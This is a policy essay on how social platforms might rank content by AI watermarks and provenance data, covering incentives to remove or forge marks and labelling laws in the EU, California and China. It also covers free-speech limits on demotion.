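| Adds a label | $1.40 | $1.12 | $35.71 |
| Halves its reach | $10 | $8 | $5 |
| Excludes it from recommendations | $20 | $16 | $2.50 |

Removing the watermark is a waste of money for this creator if the platform only labels the video, but it is worth four times its price if the platform also halves the video's reach. A removal service would then have customers even among people who make ordinary videos. Susser and colleagues similarly expect people to be more likely to remove watermarks when platforms use them for moderation than when platforms use them only to monitor how much synthetic material is around.

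Meta's rule weakens this motive, because a creator who discloses has no reason to remove the mark except to avoid the label, which is a smaller disadvantage.

A visible label and Meta's warning before publication both show evaders which files the platform recognises. A silent demotion gives them less information, but it also keeps a wrongly flagged photographer from finding out that she has something to appeal.

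Using watermarks in ranking also gives people more reason to forge them. A false AI label on a rival's photograph is a nuisance, but if the platform excludes marked images from recommendations, a forged mark can keep the photograph from being recommended on the day it is news. The forger can't alter the file the rival has already uploaded, so the risk depends mostly on how the platform treats copies. If it demotes every copy of an image when it finds a mark in one, a forger can get the original demoted by uploading a marked copy. Judging each file separately would prevent this.

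If a recommender judges each file separately, a fake with its mark removed keeps its reach even after someone posts the marked original. Posting order doesn't show which copy was altered, because a person who strips a mark may well post first. The generator's records could show it, which is another reason for companies to keep them.

### The case for catching casual users

Defenders of watermarks answer that a mark can be useful even if it can be removed. Susser and colleagues argue that removing marks at scale is complicated even for skilled attackers, so marks make misuse harder and may discourage some harmful uses. Most people who post AI pictures don't intend to deceive anyone and won't bother to remove the mark. On this view, watermarks reduce the amount of unidentified synthetic media even if determined people remove them.

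To test the claim, suppose people upload 1,000 AI items, 700 of them from generators that add a mark. Suppose also that 10% of the 700 lose their marks through editing or removal if the platform only labels marked items, and 30% do if it excludes them from recommendations. The last two columns don't count the items that replace the excluded ones in the feed.

| Policy | Items with a readable mark | Items without one | AI items eligible for recommendation | Eligible and unidentified |
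|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermarks | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Watermarks and labels | 630 | 370 | 1,000 | 370 |
| Watermarks and exclusion | 490 | 510 | 510 | 510 |

The defenders are right that either policy leaves far fewer unidentified items than no watermarks at all, but that reduction comes from the watermark and the label. Adding the exclusion raises the number of unidentified items from 370 to 510, and viewers get no warning about any of the AI items they still see in recommendations. The exclusion would leave fewer unidentified items than labels do only if it also persuaded more than a quarter of the people posting AI items to stop. If the aim is instead to reduce the total amount of AI material in the feed, the exclusion cuts it by nearly half.

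Counting items also overstates the effect of the exclusion, because the people who remove marks are probably those with the most to lose, such as operators who earn their living from views. If each of the 210 stripped items attracted ten times as many views as each of the other AI items, the exclusion would cut the number of AI items in recommendations by 49% but the viewing of AI items by only 17%.

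The friction argument is weakest where one skilled person can remove marks for everyone. Susser and colleagues may be right that few people could do this alone, but a cheap service would make it available to anyone. They also expect self-hosted models to produce only trace amounts of synthetic media, so that persuading a few large providers to add marks would cover most of it. That is reasonable as long as nobody loses reach by using a large provider. A ranking penalty gives people a reason to switch to a model that adds no mark, and its output would be as hard to identify as media whose marks had been removed.

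A platform could mistake evasion for a real drop in AI material. In the example, marked uploads fall from 630 to 490 after the exclusion begins, so a platform that counted marks would report 22% less AI material even though people were uploading as much of it as before. Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a service holds, for instance in each genre of music, and let that inform its policy on recommendations. Penalizing marked items makes that measurement less reliable.

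A generator's company could use stored fingerprints to find out how many people remove its watermarks. It would search a sample of uploads for items that match its records but have no readable mark. Ordinary editing would account for some of these, so the platform would need to compare counts from before and after the penalty began. A rise would show how many people had started removing marks to avoid the penalty. The company would have to take its fingerprints after adding the watermark, because the watermark can change them. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding TrustMark changed 62% of images so much that the ISCC code, a standard fingerprint, no longer recognised them, while another fingerprint, PDQ, failed on only 0.3%.

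## Laws on labelling and the limits they set on ranking

Platforms themselves chose almost all of the ranking rules described so far. Governments have begun to require AI companies to mark the content their generators produce, and some also require people to disclose AI-generated content. None of the three jurisdictions compared here requires platforms to rank items by provenance. China comes closest, because platforms there must label any unlabelled synthetic item they find before distributing it. The laws affect ranking mainly by giving platforms more provenance signals they can read. EU law also gives creators rights when a platform reduces their reach.

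| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Mark output so that software can recognise it, since August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, since August 2026 | Add visible and hidden labels, since September 2025 |
| People who post | Disclose deepfakes, except in purely personal use | No duty under the AI Transparency Act | Declare AI-generated content |
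| Platforms | Reduce systemic risks, with labels as one suggested measure | Show provenance data and stop stripping it, from January 2027 | Check each file's metadata and label what they find |
| Ranking | Explain it, offer a feed without profiling, and give notice of demotions | No rule | Label a synthetic item before passing it on |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. "Deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose that a text is AI-written if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

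The EU's duties to mark AI-generated content and to disclose deepfakes both began on 2 August 2026. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but this grace period did not cover deepfake disclosure. Nobody has to label a deepfake published before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

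The test for a deepfake is objective, so creators can still have to disclose a deepfake even if they meant no deception. The subject only has to be plausibly real, so a digitally de-aged actor counts, but AI soap operas with fruit as characters would not.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain who has to comply. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity must comply, and this includes agencies outside the EU if the advertisement runs there. Someone who makes a joke video of a friend for purely personal reasons does not have to comply, and neither does a platform that merely hosts other people's posts, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve any markings on them. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption for personal use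 could cover a large share of social media users.

A missing disclosure therefore doesn't show that anyone broke the law. When Instagram doesn't recommend an unlabelled deepfake that someone made for fun, it is enforcing Meta's terms, not Article 50.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice may help platforms more than the disclosure duty does. Companies that sign it agree to mark images, audio and video with at least two techniques, such as signed metadata and a watermark, and to offer a detection tool that is normally free. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, so nobody has to run each company's detector separately. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. If the shared system can handle bulk requests, a platform could check its uploads for SynthID without a private deal with Google.

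### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections and public health. Article 35 lists measures they might take, including adapting their recommender systems and putting prominent markings on generated or manipulated media that falsely appear authentic.

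Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that marking deepfakes is not a direct legal duty. Any measure a platform takes must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. One platform could therefore demote undisclosed deepfakes and present this to the Commission as a way of reducing risk, while another could rely on labels alone.

The DSA's description of deceptive media also covers material made without AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues give computer-generated imagery and video game footage as examples. A ranking rule that checks only for AI markers would therefore miss game footage passed off as a real battle.

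Article 27 requires all platforms except the smallest companies to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they need not publish the weights. A rule that excludes all undisclosed synthetic video would surely belong in that explanation, but a platform could plausibly leave out a 10% ranking boost for signed photographs as too minor.

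Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Ranking by provenance is compatible with this because it needs only facts about the item. A feed that demoted AI items equally for everyone would satisfy Article 38, even though people who like AI art could not avoid the demotion.

### Notice and appeal when reach falls

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give its reasons when it restricts an item's visibility, including by demotion, because the item is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The notice must set out the facts, the rule applied, any use of automated means and the ways to contest the decision. Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. Users can also go to a certified outside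 body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

Courts have applied these rules to cases where a platform reduced an account's reach. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had not given adequate reasons for limiting the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher.

If Instagram mistakes a Lisbon photographer's real picture for an unlabelled AI image and stops recommending it, she is entitled to know that this happened, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. An author whose post LinkedIn holds back as AI slop should have the same rights if LinkedIn does so because the post breaks its terms.

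The condition about breaking the terms leaves a large gap in Article 17. If a recommender predicts that viewers will skip a labelled video and ranks it lower, the platform has not accused the creator of any violation, so Article 17 probably doesn't apply. Snapchat's rule is harder to classify because Snap allows wholly AI-generated videos on the service but makes them ineligible for Spotlight. A lawyer could argue either way about whether such a video is incompatible with Snap's terms.

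Uplifts fall outside Article 17 more clearly. If a platform demotes the unsigned images of thousands of photographers because its terms require signatures, it should send each of them a notice. It could avoid those notices and the appeals by raising signed photographs instead, which can produce the same order among images.

Even where the right to complain applies, a decision on a news photograph may come too late to matter.

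News organisations have an extra safeguard. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, the subject of the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), lets media companies declare themselves to very large platforms. Among other things, they must state that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Before restricting the visibility of their content for breaking its terms, the platform normally has to give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. A newspaper can therefore contest a wrongly flagged photograph before it loses reach, which a freelance photographer posting the same picture can't do. The safeguard does not apply when the platform acts to reduce systemic risks under the DSA.

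### California

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026, and the legislature has already rewritten much of it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the latest changes, which became law on 30 September. The Act used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users but now covers any that the public in California can use. Providers must still put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

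A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extended the Act to platforms and cameras. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in what they distribute. They must show users whether the data identifies an item as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the details. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the current text, which also bars platforms from knowingly stripping this data from uploads or downloads where keeping it is technically feasible. Platforms can ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard.

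The ban on stripping provenance records could fix a problem that the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found on all four platforms. A copy downloaded from one platform would keep its record, so the next platform could treat it like the original. The exception for technical feasibility may weaken the ban, because compressing a video changes its data. The platform then has to write a new signed record that refers to the old one, and some may argue that this is impractical.

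Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must embed a hidden disclosure by default. This should raise the share of photographs that are signed, so a ranking uplift for signed photographs would gradually put people with older phones at a greater disadvantage.

The Act sets no rules for how platforms rank content, and it gives creators no right to complain about lost reach. Only public officials can sue, for $5,000 per violation, and CalMatters (2026) reproduces a clause that makes each day a separate violation. A single continuing breach would cost about $1.8 million a year, which is small for a company the size of Meta.

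Other American states may choose differently. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 mostly American bills and laws on marking AI content from 2022 to the start of 2025, and only seven had passed.

### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Generators must add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the company responsible. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The Measures also ban maliciously removing or forging labels, and offering tools for doing so. This ban could raise the price of the mark-removal services described in the previous section, at least for those within reach of the Chinese authorities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) analysed a draft of the state's 2025 amendment that contained a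 similar ban.

Platforms have to check the metadata of uploads and choose among three notices:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the item is AI-generated.
- If it doesn't but the user declares AI use, the notice describes the item as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, the notice describes the item as suspected to be AI-generated.

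A recommender could use these levels as a rough measure of confidence and act only on the first. The Measures don't require platforms to do this or to demote labelled items. A platform that limits the distribution of undeclared items does so under its own user agreement.

An older Chinese rule, in the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, does affect distribution. A platform that discovers synthetic information without a conspicuous label must add one before transmitting it further. The creator need not lose any reach, because the platform can add the label at once. Under Meta's rule, by contrast, the item stays out of recommendations until the creator adds the label or wins a review.

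The 2022 provisions go much further, requiring platforms to actively place information that matches "mainstream values" on home pages and trending lists. This rule concerns an item's message, not its origin. But critics of government control over ranking can cite it as evidence that such control may extend to political content, and a government that already directs prominent placement could easily add provenance to its instructions.

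### Curation and the First Amendment

In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) makes it hard to defend a government order to rank content by provenance. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from "censoring" users for their viewpoints, and its definition of censoring included reducing a post's visibility.

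The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform with a feed such as Facebook's produces an expressive compilation when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. Under the First Amendment, the government can't override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

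The opinion did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. A feed that only predicts engagement might therefore have weaker protection. A platform that demotes undisclosed AI content because it objects to deception is applying its own standard, so a provenance rule makes its feed look more like the protected kind.

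Creators who lose reach under such a rule have no First Amendment claim against the platform, because the amendment restrains only the government. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim by the conservative media group PragerU, which had sued after YouTube limited access to some of its videos.

A law ordering the same demotion would be a government decision. If a state required platforms to halve the reach of unlabelled synthetic video, platforms could object that the state had replaced their editorial judgment, and creators could object that it had penalised their speech for lacking a notice.

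The state would have a better argument than Texas had, because preventing deception is a more acceptable aim than rebalancing opinion, and the rule would apply to every viewpoint. But the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. Opponents would also argue that a label deals with the deception while restricting speech less. A general demotion order would therefore probably fail, while a narrow rule against fraudulent advertisements would stand a better chance.

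California's experience with election deepfakes supports this view. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) notes that courts have blocked two of the state's 2024 laws. One required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes in the months before a vote, and the other restricted people's ability to distribute them. In 2025 a federal judge held that the first conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and that the second violated the First Amendment. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice.

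California's platform duties for 2027 are easier to defend in court, because they require platforms to show facts about a file and don't regulate its rank. American courts usually review compelled disclosure of uncontroversial facts in commercial settings more leniently than other compelled speech. Notice and appeal rights like those in the DSA would be harder to defend. The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions, and in Moody the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether this burden would unduly hinder the platforms' own expression.

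Instead of passing a law, officials might informally press platforms to demote AI content. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. Officials may still urge a platform to act, and it can be hard to prove whether they urged or coerced it.

### Proportionality and satire in Europe

EU law allows governments to restrict speech more readily, but under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on expression must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate. To judge proportionality, courts ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

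A law ordering platforms to demote undisclosed deepfakes would easily meet the first condition, since preventing deception is a legitimate aim. Labels would be the obvious milder measure, so the government would have to show that they are not enough. It might argue that labelling some fakes makes the unlabelled ones more believable. But demotion depends on the same detection as labelling, so it would miss those fakes too.

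Errors would matter a lot in the last step. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice said that an automatic copyright filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Demotion is milder than blocking because the post stays online. But even the researchers who ran the audit sometimes disagreed about which posts were deepfakes, and software would have to make the same judgment on millions of uploads.

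A ranking penalty for unlabelled AI content can apply to satire that complies with the law, even if the detector works. Article 50 has a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, whose makers only need to disclose the AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedian who makes a deepfake of a finance minister singing about the budget might do this with a line in the opening titles. If Instagram's software detects the AI but finds no Instagram label, Instagram can still stop recommending the sketch, because its ranking system doesn't read the disclosure that viewers see in the titles.

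Political speakers have the most to lose from such mistakes, since a demotion in the last week of a campaign can't be undone after the vote. They may also be targets of forged watermarks. The California committee describes an easy way to forge one, by running a genuine picture through an AI generator that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. If the law required platforms to demote marked pictures, they would have to demote this copy too, even if it showed a mayor taking a bribe.

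The Charter binds EU institutions and governments, but Article 14 of the DSA extends some of its protection to platforms' own rules. The article requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately, with due regard to users' freedom of expression. An EU creator can therefore argue that excluding a harmless labelled cartoon is disproportionate, an argument that an American court would reject.

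### Whether lost reach is lost speech

These legal questions involve a dispute about whether demotion restricts speech at all. Suppose a creator with 2,000 followers usually gets 40,000 views per video, 38,000 of them through recommendations. If the platform makes her videos ineligible for recommendation, she can still post them but loses 95% of her views. People speak publicly to be heard, so a rule that cuts off most of a speaker's audience has much the same effect as removing the speech. The DSA partly reflects this view by treating demotion as a restriction for which platforms must give reasons.

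The usual reply is that no one is owed a recommendation. The researcher Renée DiResta argued in a 2018 *Wired* essay that free speech is not the same as free reach, and in 2023 X adopted a similar phrase as its moderation policy. A feed has limited space, so the 38,000 views that one creator loses go to others, and a right to be recommended would let one creator take another's place. The creator's followers can still watch her videos. In the United States, such a right would also force platforms to promote speech they don't want to promote.

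This reply refutes the claim to a particular rank, but it doesn't show that every ground for demotion is acceptable. If a platform gave her place to someone else because of her religion, the decision would be wrong even though the total number of views stayed the same. Demoting an item because of its provenance is easier to defend when it protects viewers from a false impression than when they already know the item is synthetic.

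Critics also answer that a few companies control most discovery. A writer rejected by one magazine can try hundreds of others, but a video maker excluded from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram has few alternatives. The Supreme Court gave some weight to a similar argument in the 1990s, when it upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because each company controlled what reached its subscribers' homes. In Moody, the majority declined to extend that reasoning to Texas's law, which aimed to change the mix of opinions in the feed.

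The concentration argument is stronger if platforms share their signals. Suppose five platforms each wrongly flag 1% of human creators. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five flag a given creator is one in ten billion. If all five use the same detector, the chance is 1%, and she may have nowhere to find an audience. Deezer already licenses its detector to other companies, and a common list of trusted signers would have a similar effect on photographers outside it. A legal order to demote flagged work would deliberately make the result uniform across platforms.

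Market concentration is a better argument for requiring platforms to follow fair procedures than for controlling how they rank content. A dominant platform can explain its provenance rules, notify the people it demotes and correct its mistakes while still deciding what to recommend. The EU's rules come close to requiring this, but they don't protect a creator who drops in the ranking because the platform raised everyone else.
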